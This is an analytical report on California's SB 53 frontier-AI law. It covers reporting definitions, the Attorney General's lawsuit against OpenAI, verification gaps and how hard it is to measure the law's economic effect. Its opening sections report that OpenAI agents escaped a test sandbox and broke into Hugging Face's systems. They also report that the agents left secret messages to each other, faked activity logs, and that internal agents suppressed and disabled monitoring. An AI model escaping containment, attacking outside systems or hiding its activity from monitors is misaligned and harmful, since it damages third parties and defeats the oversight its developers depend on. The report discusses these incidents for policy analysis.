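In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The state later alleged that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

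The break-in clearly falls outside three of SB 53's four definitions of a critical safety incident:

| Definition | What happened at Hugging Face | Did it qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with or theft of model weights, causing death or injury | No known access to frontier model weights, and no known injuries | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | A cyberattack without human oversight, but with far less known harm than the law's definition requires | No |
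| Loss of control causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but there were no known injuries | No |
| Deceiving the developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents faked some of their activity logs during a hacking test | Arguable |

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said at an Assembly hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the local news site Mission Local. But the hack may have met the fourth definition. The nonprofit METR found that agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their logs, which looks like an attempt to avoid monitoring. METR published this in late August, so Cal OES may not have known about it when Snow testified.

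SB 53 excludes only evaluations designed to provoke the deceptive behavior itself. KQED interprets the exclusion more broadly, as covering the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running, but OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not to provoke agents into misleading the company about what they were doing.

The incident would also have to show a materially increased catastrophic risk. The agents attacked an outside company without permission, and OpenAI was worried enough to pause some training. But an attack affecting five datasets is far less serious than one causing 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the act does not define how large an increase in risk is "material". Snow's conclusion is therefore defensible, though less obvious than his testimony suggested.

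It is unclear whether OpenAI reported the break-in to Cal OES anyway. KQED reported that a spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, which may or may not include Cal OES. Snow's testimony shows that the agency knew of the break-in by August 10, but it could have learned about it from the news. If SB 53 had required a report, the deadline would have been August 5 at the latest, 15 days after OpenAI announced the break-in.

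New York considered a broader rule than California's. As it stood in September 2025, its bill would have required reports even when an incident created only the potential for serious harm, according to Winshell. The Hugging Face break-in would have been a much stronger candidate for reporting under that wording. Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. By late August, OpenAI was asking California for a stricter law, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported.

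Mission Local also described incidents in which models from Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, and one in May in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website. It concluded that SB 53 did not cover those either.

A later disclosure might fit the law better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If this happened during ordinary use, the exclusion for evaluations would not apply. The law would still require that the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Incident reports are confidential, so the public can't find out whether OpenAI filed one.

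### What does California's lawsuit rely on?

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September, served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30 and sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. His office's press release, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

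The suit has two known legal grounds. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive. He also alleges that the company's conduct is a public nuisance, which under state law means interference with rights shared by a community or a large number of people. Boone, Xinhua and Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, agree on these grounds, and none mentions SB 53.

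The suit therefore appears to rely on other law. SB 53 could still support the suit, because California courts allow the state to use a violation of another statute as evidence that a business practice was unlawful. But Bonta requested fines under the Unfair Competition Law, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant.

Bonta may have had several reasons for using the older laws. Cal OES had already stated that the break-in was not reportable, so a claim about failing to report it would have been awkward. A claim that OpenAI broke its framework would also have been difficult, because the company had promised to assess risks from internal use only "in some cases". SB 53's main remedy is a fine, while Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

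He also compared AI to cars and toys, which companies may not build or test without safeguards if people could get hurt. On that view, the state can act against an unsafe experiment without a special AI law.

The fines may matter less than the court orders. At $2,500 each, 400 violations would equal one maximum penalty under SB 53, or $1 million. The complaint names two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and refers to more than 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents once against each defendant, the fines would total $400,000. They could be far higher if the court counted every customer whom OpenAI misled.

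According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged those 80 or more incidents to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI may not have broken SB 53 by keeping the rest private, because losing control of a model is reportable only if it causes death or injury or meets one of the law's other definitions.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar incidents, but Bonta's case also concerns what OpenAI told the public and how it responded to warning signs. Other companies may have behaved differently in those respects. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

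### The enforcement record

| 2026 | What happened | Law involved | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | The Midas Project accused OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex | SB 53 | None |
| August | Assembly committee held a hearing on the Hugging Face break-in | SB 53 | Cal OES testified that OpenAI did not have to report it |
| September | The Midas Project accused OpenAI over missing risk tiers | SB 53 | None |
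| September | Attorney General investigated OpenAI and issued a subpoena | Unclear | Lawsuit in November |
| September | News reports described a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into several developers | Federal law | Unclear |
| November | Attorney General sued OpenAI | Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance | Pending |

CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* linked the subpoena to a series of incidents, not just the one at Hugging Face. The federal inquiry is less certain. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* described reports that that inquiry was likely to escalate.

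There is no known penalty or lawsuit under SB 53's own penalty section. The first such suit would be a public court filing and probably major news, so one is unlikely to exist. An investigation could easily go unnoticed because the Attorney General's office declines to confirm investigations.

The record also contains almost nothing about other developers. Both complaints under SB 53 concern OpenAI, but that may be because the Midas Project examined OpenAI more closely or because OpenAI made more specific promises. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

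### What outsiders cannot see

Much of the evidence about compliance goes only to the state, because incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports to the Attorney General are exempt from the public records law.

The internal-use summaries could be especially informative, because the break-in involved a model that OpenAI had not yet released. If six large developers followed the standard three-month schedule, they would send 24 summaries a year. But if a developer skipped one, probably only that developer and Cal OES would know.

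The state's first reports, due from January 1, 2027, will be anonymized and aggregated, and they do not have to cover the internal-use summaries. If Cal OES reported that two models had deceived their developers in 2026, readers would not learn which companies were involved or whether those companies had followed their frameworks.

A report of zero incidents would be even harder to interpret. Three of the four definitions require actual harm, so zero could mean that nobody was hurt. It could also mean that developers interpreted the deception rule narrowly or failed to report an incident.

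### Who checks, and who can speak up?

Critics of SB 53 argue that because it doesn't require audits, it provides no systematic way to verify what developers disclose. In 2026, most outside checking came from groups that relied on developers for information. The Midas Project, for example, compared published documents, so it could find only problems visible in them.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, had more access when they investigated the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI set the limits. They could examine only 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate whether the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded, according to Mission Local. Calvin thought the researchers had done a good job but that their report left out "OpenAI's organizational failures".

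Those omissions matter for enforcing SB 53, which requires frameworks to cover incident response and internal governance. An investigation that leaves out the company's response can explain what the models did without showing whether the company kept its promises.

Employees could fill some of these gaps, but SB 53's whistleblower rules exclude contractors and protect only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. For example, an engineer who maintains test servers might notice agents exchanging secret messages and still not qualify for protection.

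California's general whistleblower law protects many other employees who report a suspected legal violation to the government. It is less useful to a worker who sees something dangerous that may be legal. This could happen in a case like the Hugging Face break-in, which a state official decided OpenAI had no duty to report.

Mission Local reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a public letter calling for slower development. Employees can sign such a letter without revealing confidential information, so it carries less legal and professional risk than reporting that their employer skipped a promised test.

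### The case for starting with disclosure

In the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report, Ziosi and twelve co-authors defended the choice to begin with transparency. They argued that because AI changes so quickly, governments may lock in rules that don't work if they regulate too early, but may leave the public exposed to serious risks if they wait. Disclosure produces evidence for later rules while letting companies, which have much of the technical expertise, design their own risk management.

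This approach, which they call "trust but verify", also depends on government bodies checking companies' claims. Ziosi and co-authors do not think California has finished that part. They want the state to strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that could fully automate AI research.

Several people behind the report now work for organizations that apply SB 53 or may have to follow it. One co-author works at Cal OES and another at Anthropic, and a member of the report's advisory group has joined OpenAI. These connections don't make the report's argument wrong.

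The events of 2026 partly support the argument. The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's promises with its releases because OpenAI had published its frameworks and system cards. The Hugging Face break-in also gave legislators an example they could use to improve the definitions, since it was a serious incident that the reporting rules may have missed.

SB 53's weakness is in verification. The allegation that OpenAI had lost control of agents more than 80 times came from a state investigation, not from a document the law required the company to publish. Cal OES may have learned more from confidential reports, and legislators could still use that information to revise the law. But OpenAI's voluntary disclosure and the investigation that followed first drew attention to the problem.

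## Can the law's effect be separated from everything else?

The law's effect on investment mostly can't be separated from everything else. A search of the web and research papers found no study that estimates SB 53's effect on funding, company formation or developer behavior. The standard statistical methods would be hard to apply because the law covers about six companies, no other state resembles California, and several other policies arrived in the same months. SB 53 could have reduced the number of venture deals in California by roughly a tenth without the drop standing out in the data. Its effect is easier to trace in what developers write, since some documents exist only because the law requires them.

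### The comparison an economist would want

SB 53's effect is the gap between what happened and the counterfactual, what would have happened without the law. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so economists usually estimate it from places that did not adopt the policy. The most common method is called difference-in-differences:

Estimated effect = (California after − California before) − (other states after − other states before)

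Suppose California has 10% fewer deals after the law and other states have 4% fewer. The method attributes the six-point difference to the law. Johnson (2023) explains in *Economic research on privacy regulation* that this relies on two assumptions: that both groups would have followed parallel trends without the policy, and that the policy does not affect the comparison group.

Venture funding clearly breaks the first assumption. California companies raised about $96 billion per half-year in 2025, and companies elsewhere raised $64 billion. In the first half of 2026, the Bay Area and Los Angeles raised about $333 billion, and the rest of the country $78 billion. The formula then gives (333 − 96) − (78 − 64), so SB 53 would have raised California's funding by $223 billion in six months. OpenAI and Anthropic alone raised about $217 billion in that time. The answer depends almost entirely on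 how one treats a few rounds:

| Rounds left out | "Effect" of SB 53 over six months |
|---|---|
| None | +$223 billion |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's large rounds in both years | +$33 billion |
| The same, plus xAI, Waymo and Databricks in 2026 | −$11 billion |

The last row is unfair to California because it removes three extra companies from 2026 only. But no list of rounds to remove is obviously correct, and the result can be positive or negative depending on the list, so this method does not measure the law's effect.

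### Why other states make a poor comparison

A synthetic control is a more careful version of the same idea. Instead of averaging all the other states, the economist looks for a weighted blend that tracked California closely before the law:

Estimated effect = California after − (w₁ × New York after + w₂ × Massachusetts after + ...)

The weights are usually zero or positive and add up to one, so the blend cannot exceed the highest state in it. New York ranked second in 2025, with less than half of California's share of US venture deals, so no such blend of other states can reach California's level.

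An economist could match growth rates instead of levels, but California's recent growth came from an industry that other states have much less of. According to CSET's *California's Approach to AI Governance*, California companies received more than half of the world's venture funding for AI startups in 2023. A blend of New York, Massachusetts and Texas might have grown at a similar rate to California before 2024 without sharing in the boom that followed.

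Comparing states has a more basic problem, which is that a developer's duties under SB 53 do not depend on where it is headquartered. If the law raised costs equally for Microsoft in Washington and OpenAI in San Francisco, a comparison between the two states would find no effect. It could detect only effects tied to location, such as founders avoiding California because they expect stricter laws later.

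Comparing covered companies with uncovered ones would avoid that problem, but there are too few companies. The ideal comparison would be between frontier developers just above and just below $500 million in revenue. Most of the six companies that are probably covered have revenue far above that.

Effects that cross state lines also distort the estimate. If a startup moves from San Francisco to Austin before its next round, California loses one deal and the comparison group gains one, so the difference in deal counts changes by two. If investors become wary of AI startups everywhere because they expect other states to copy California, deals fall in both groups and the estimate is close to zero.

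A before-and-after comparison also depends on when "before" ends. Investors had reason to worry about a California frontier AI law by August 2024, when the consulting firm Encina Advisors published an analysis of SB 1047. The analysis forecast that substantial parts of the state's AI-related industries would shut down or leave if the bill passed, according to CalChamber Alert's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024). If investors believed this and held back, investment in 2024 was already lower than it would have been, and a comparison with 2026 would understate the total harm. The veto of SB 1047 a month later may have reversed some of that caution.

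California's deal share rose in 2024, which is evidence against a large early reaction, although the share might have risen further without SB 1047. An economist could reasonably measure the law's effect from August 2024, from July 2025 when Wiener added the disclosure rules to SB 53, from the signing in September 2025, or from January 1, 2026, and each choice gives a different baseline.

### What size of effect could go unseen?

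Deal share offers the best chance of detecting an effect on ordinary startups. Investors made about 15,400 US deals in 2025, or 3,850 a quarter. If each deal had an independent 31.5% chance of being Californian, the standard error of the state's share in one quarter would be:

√(0.315 × 0.685 ÷ 3,850) = 0.0075, or 0.75 percentage points

Both quarters in a comparison include chance variation, so the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of a single quarter, or about 1.06 points. If only chance were at work, two quarters would differ by less than 2.1 points (1.96 standard errors) 95% of the time. A fall from 31.5% to 29.5% could therefore easily be due to chance.

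The test is even weaker than this suggests. If the law truly reduced the share by 2.1 points, a comparison of two quarters would detect the change only about half the time, because random variation would be as likely to shrink the measured fall as to enlarge it. The effect would have to be about 3 points for researchers to detect it four times out of five.

Using whole years reduces the variation due to chance to about 1 point. But California's share rose by 2.6 points between 2023 and 2024, when the state had no frontier AI law in force. That is about five standard errors, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Something else, perhaps the AI boom, moved the share, and a similar shift could happen in any year. More data would not remove this kind of variation.

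The number of lost deals needed to explain each drop in California's share depends on whether those deals moved to other states or never happened. Deals that never happen also lower the national total, so it takes more of them to reduce California's share by the same amount.

| Fall in California's share over a year | Why it could go unnoticed | Deals lost, if all moved elsewhere | Deals lost, if none happened |
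|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | Chance between two years | 154 (3%) | 222 (5%) |
| 2 points | Chance between two quarters | 308 (6%) | 437 (9%) |
| 2.6 points | As large as the 2023–24 change | 400 (8%) | 563 (12%) |

The percentages are shares of California's roughly 4,850 deals a year. SB 53 could therefore have reduced the number of deals in the state by 400 to 560 in a year, and the change would be no larger than one that happened without the law. It could equally have added several hundred deals, for example by reassuring investors, and that would be just as hard to detect.

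These calculations also assume complete records, so they would be less certain if the errors in PitchBook's estimates of unrecorded deals differed by region. The problem is worse for new frontier labs, because there are so few that losing two could matter a great deal but would not be noticeable in a count of thousands.

### How economists studied the EU's privacy law

The closest precedent is research on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that the EU enacted in April 2016 and began enforcing on May 25, 2018. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared venture deals in 24 EU countries with deals in US states between July 2017 and September 2018. Their main equation was, in words:

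Deals = location effect + industry effect + week effect + δ × local economic conditions + β × GDPR + error

They applied it to weekly deal counts for each country or US state, split into two broad industry groups. The location effect accounts for lasting differences, such as Germany having more startups than Estonia. The week effect accounts for changes on both continents at once. "GDPR" equals 1 for EU countries after enforcement began and 0 otherwise, so β is the difference-in-differences estimate.

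The researchers found 17.6% fewer EU deals than expected from the US trend, and 39.6% less money per deal. They found no significant difference between EU and US trends in the months before enforcement. The estimated fall in deal numbers depended on the method, however. A simpler regression put it at 9%, and leaving out May 2018 raised the original estimate to 23%.

Three of the later versions used more data or a different comparison:

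| Version | Comparison | Main estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Journal article, 2021 | EU with the US and the rest of the world | 26% fewer EU deals |
| Follow-up paper, June 2025 | EU with the US, by where the investors were based | 21% fewer EU deals led by US investors |
| Revised follow-up paper | Industries that depend more or less on data, in both regions | 19% fewer rounds with US investors and no EU investors |

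*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* reported much smaller effects after the EU enacted GDPR in 2016 than after enforcement began. If investors treat AI laws the same way, most of any reaction to SB 53 should have come in 2026, after the law took effect, and anticipation is a smaller problem than it first appears. But companies had two years to prepare for GDPR and only three months to prepare for SB 53.

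Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, also estimated a 13% fall in EU deals by EU investors, but it was not statistically significant, even with six years of data from two continents. A 13% fall in California's deals would be slightly larger than the largest effect in the detectability table.

Other researchers have questioned whether the US was a clean comparison. In *Does EU-Consumer Privacy Harm Financing of US-App-Startups?*, Kircher and Förderer (2021) found that GDPR reduced funding for affected US app startups and made them more likely to close, compared with unaffected US startups. If GDPR also reduced funding in the original comparison group, the original estimates were too small. Jia, Jin and Wagman had warned in 2018 that the estimates would be too large if investors moved money from Europe to the US, because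 that money would be counted twice, as a loss in Europe and a gain in the US.

Johnson adds that any unrelated shock to the EU economy after May 2018 would bias many of these studies. The revised follow-up by Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) partly addresses this by comparing industries within each region, so a shock that hit all European startups equally would cancel out. The same approach could remove some confounders for SB 53, such as a tax that drove investors of every kind out of California and so affected AI and biotech startups alike. But it would not remove the effect of the AI boom, which raised funding specifically for AI companies in California.

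GDPR was easier to study than SB 53 mainly because it reached so many companies. It applied to most businesses that handled EU residents' personal data, including thousands of startups, and the maximum fine was 4% of global revenue. The comparison group was a large venture market with an average number of weekly deals per state and industry group similar to the EU's. With 24 countries under the law, a bad year in one of them would mostly average out. SB 53 is being studied in only one state, so anything else that happened in California during 2026 looks like an effect of the law.

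The GDPR estimates help rule out a very large effect. If SB 53 had prevented 26% of California's deals and nothing else had changed, the state's share would have dropped from 31.5% to about 25%. But the Bay Area and Los Angeles alone had 27% in the second quarter of 2026. A 17.6% reduction would have left California with 27.5%, which the available figures cannot rule out. A reduction that large is still implausible, because GDPR imposed costs directly on young companies and SB 53 does not.

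Johnson also warns against assuming that companies follow a law as written. Many firms were not ready when GDPR enforcement began, and websites that cut back on outside tracking tools mostly returned to their earlier use of them within months. An estimate for SB 53 based on 2026 data would likewise measure how investors reacted to a law the state had barely enforced, and a large first penalty could change their behavior.

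### What else happened at the same time?

Each event in the table is a confounder, another influence that could hide harm caused by SB 53 or make the law look more harmful than it was.

| Date | Event | Likely distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 to 2026 | AI boom, with the largest rounds in the Bay Area | Hides harm |
| December 11, 2025 | Federal executive order against state AI laws | Hides harm |
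| December 2025 | New York's governor signs a similar law | Hides harm in comparisons with New York |
| January 1, 2026 | Residency cutoff for the proposed billionaire tax | Exaggerates harm |
| June and September 2026 | Drafts in Congress that would override state AI laws | Hides harm |
| July 2026 | Illinois enacts a law with mandatory audits | Hides harm in comparisons with Illinois |
| September 2026 | California's audit laws and Executive Order N-9-26 | Exaggerates harm |
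| November 2026 | AI stocks fall | Exaggerates harm |

Two of these events happened in the month before SB 53 took effect, and the tax cutoff fell on the day it took effect, so even perfect daily investment data could not easily separate their effects from the law's. The distortions also vary too much in size to cancel out. The boom added hundreds of billions of dollars to California's funding, far more than any plausible effect of an audit registry.

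#### Federal attempts to override state laws

Investors had reason to doubt that SB 53 would last. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, then dropped it. On December 11, 73 days after Newsom signed SB 53, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 (Federal Register, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). According to CSIS, the order's two main threats are a task force to challenge state AI laws and possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous AI laws". AGORA's database summary, *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, gives broadband money as an example of such funding.

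An executive order does not repeal a state law, and SB 53 stayed in force. But investors would care about the chance that a court or Congress might later strike it down. If they put that chance at q, a simple model of their reaction is:

Observed effect = (1 − q) × effect of a law they expect to last

Suppose a permanent SB 53 would reduce California's share of deals by 3 percentage points, but investors think there is a 50% chance that the law will soon be gone. The share would then fall by 1.5 points, which could be random variation over two quarters. The law would look harmless partly because investors doubted it would last.

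A draft bill in Congress gave investors more reason to expect a change. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). During that time, states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models." Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that large developers would still have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. An investor who expected the bill to pass would therefore still expect disclosure duties, so the discount in the formula should be smaller than the chance of the bill passing.

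By September, the Senate was discussing a stricter bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft that would override state AI laws but also give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. Fear of that bill could reduce AI investment in every state. Comparing California with Texas would mostly cancel out this effect, but simply comparing 2025 with 2026 would wrongly attribute it to SB 53.

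#### Similar laws in New York and Illinois

New York has the second-largest share of deals and would be the natural comparison for California if it didn't have a similar law. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December. Like SB 53, RAISE requires developers to publish safety frameworks. CSIS notes that RAISE sets a shorter deadline than SB 53 for incident reports, at 72 hours, but has no whistleblower protections.

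Illinois went further by enacting SB 315 in July 2026. The law will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits starting in 2028, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). California's Legislature had removed a similar requirement from SB 53.

If frontier AI laws discourage investment, they may now be doing so in New York and Illinois too. California would then look no worse than those states even if all three were losing companies to Texas. An economist could leave New York and Illinois out of the comparison, but the remaining states are even less like California.

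#### California's later laws

SB 813 and AB 1405, the two laws on AI auditors that Newsom signed in September 2026, do not require any developer to be audited. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency can recognize organizations as independent verifiers if they show expertise, independence and documented methods. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that the criteria are due on May 1, 2027, and that courts may treat an audit as relevant to liability but not as conclusive.

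WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) groups California with Connecticut and Virginia as states with an audit framework. The similarity is loose, since Connecticut started a pilot program for up to five verifiers and Virginia only asked a commission to study the idea. WilmerHale also notes that California lawmakers passed dozens of AI and privacy bills on the last day of the 2026 session, including limits on how employers use automated decisions. Those bills reach many more companies than SB 53 does.

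Executive Order N-9-26 is more likely to worry investors. According to Moses, Newsom issued it on September 18 and asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory independent verification, auditors embedded in companies, kill switches and broader incident reporting. Several of these resemble parts of SB 1047. The recommendations were due on November 16, and Moses wrote the next day that the state had not published them.

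If AI investment in California weakened in late 2026, this order would be a more plausible regulatory cause than a disclosure law that investors had known about for a year. SB 53 could still be partly responsible if it made stricter rules politically easier to pass and those rules drove investors away. It might instead have delayed stricter rules. Investment data cannot show which happened, because the answer depends on how legislators and the governor would have acted without SB 53.

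### Which documents would exist without SB 53?

The law's effect is easier to separate out in developers' documents, because a document contains evidence of why the company wrote it. CSIS compared nine state, international and industry frameworks and found four duties in all of them: adopting a safety framework, assessing risks, reducing them and publishing the framework. The nine include the Seoul commitments of 2024, which predate SB 53, so a published framework in 2026 is poor evidence that the law worked.

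| What developers produce | Would it exist without SB 53? | Main alternative cause |
|---|---|---|
| A public safety framework | Yes, for all the likely covered developers | Seoul commitments |
| System cards with risk assessments | Mostly | Existing practice |
| Separate compliance documents, such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's | Probably, but in a different form or less publicly | EU Code of Practice |
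| A public justification within 30 days of a material change | Unlikely as a regular duty | Voluntary changelogs |
| Summaries of internal-use risk for Cal OES | No | None before New York's law |
| Incident reports to Cal OES | No | None, though developers might notify other authorities |

A framework's wording can help show what shaped it. Zhu found that Anthropic's compliance framework follows SB 53 almost word for word where the company promises a changelog with justifications within 30 days of a material update. The matching deadline and wording make it very unlikely that this promise came from the Seoul commitments. By the same test, California probably shaped xAI's December 2025 framework, and the EU probably shaped the June 2026 version.

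Anthropic and xAI published their documents just before SB 53's deadline, which also suggests that the law prompted them. OpenAI's came months later and was also written for the EU, so California may have prompted OpenAI to publish it, while Europe influenced much of its content.

Wording and timing are better evidence about the text than about what companies do. A developer might copy SB 53's language to describe a process it had run for years. Showing that the law changed the process would require evidence such as a new test, a new team or a launch decision that the company would otherwise have made differently.

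Naver, a South Korean developer that the law does not cover, also revised its framework in 2026, so a revision alone is not evidence of the law's influence. A better comparison would track one provision, such as anonymous reporting by employees, at covered and uncovered companies before and after January 2026. But only twelve developers had published frameworks to compare, and several of them had never revised theirs before 2026.

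Federal policy also affected how developers tested their models. CSIS reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in 2026 to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate their models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI already had such agreements. If system cards now describe more outside testing, these agreements could explain it, because SB 53 requires developers to disclose the extent of outside involvement but doesn't require outside testing.

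The summaries for Cal OES are the clearest product of the law. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests that companies could base public reports on these summaries, with sensitive parts removed, since they already have to write them. It also cautions that outsiders cannot confirm what a developer reports about its internal models without access to those models. Because the summaries are confidential, the public cannot examine SB 53's most distinctive effect on developers.

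Future changes could provide better tests. When another company becomes a large frontier developer, researchers could compare its documents from before and after, as long as the EU's rules stayed the same. If Congress overrode SB 53 without replacing its duties, researchers could see which documents companies stopped producing. That would work only if New York's law stopped applying at the same time, because a developer that still needed a framework for New York would have little reason to take down its California one.
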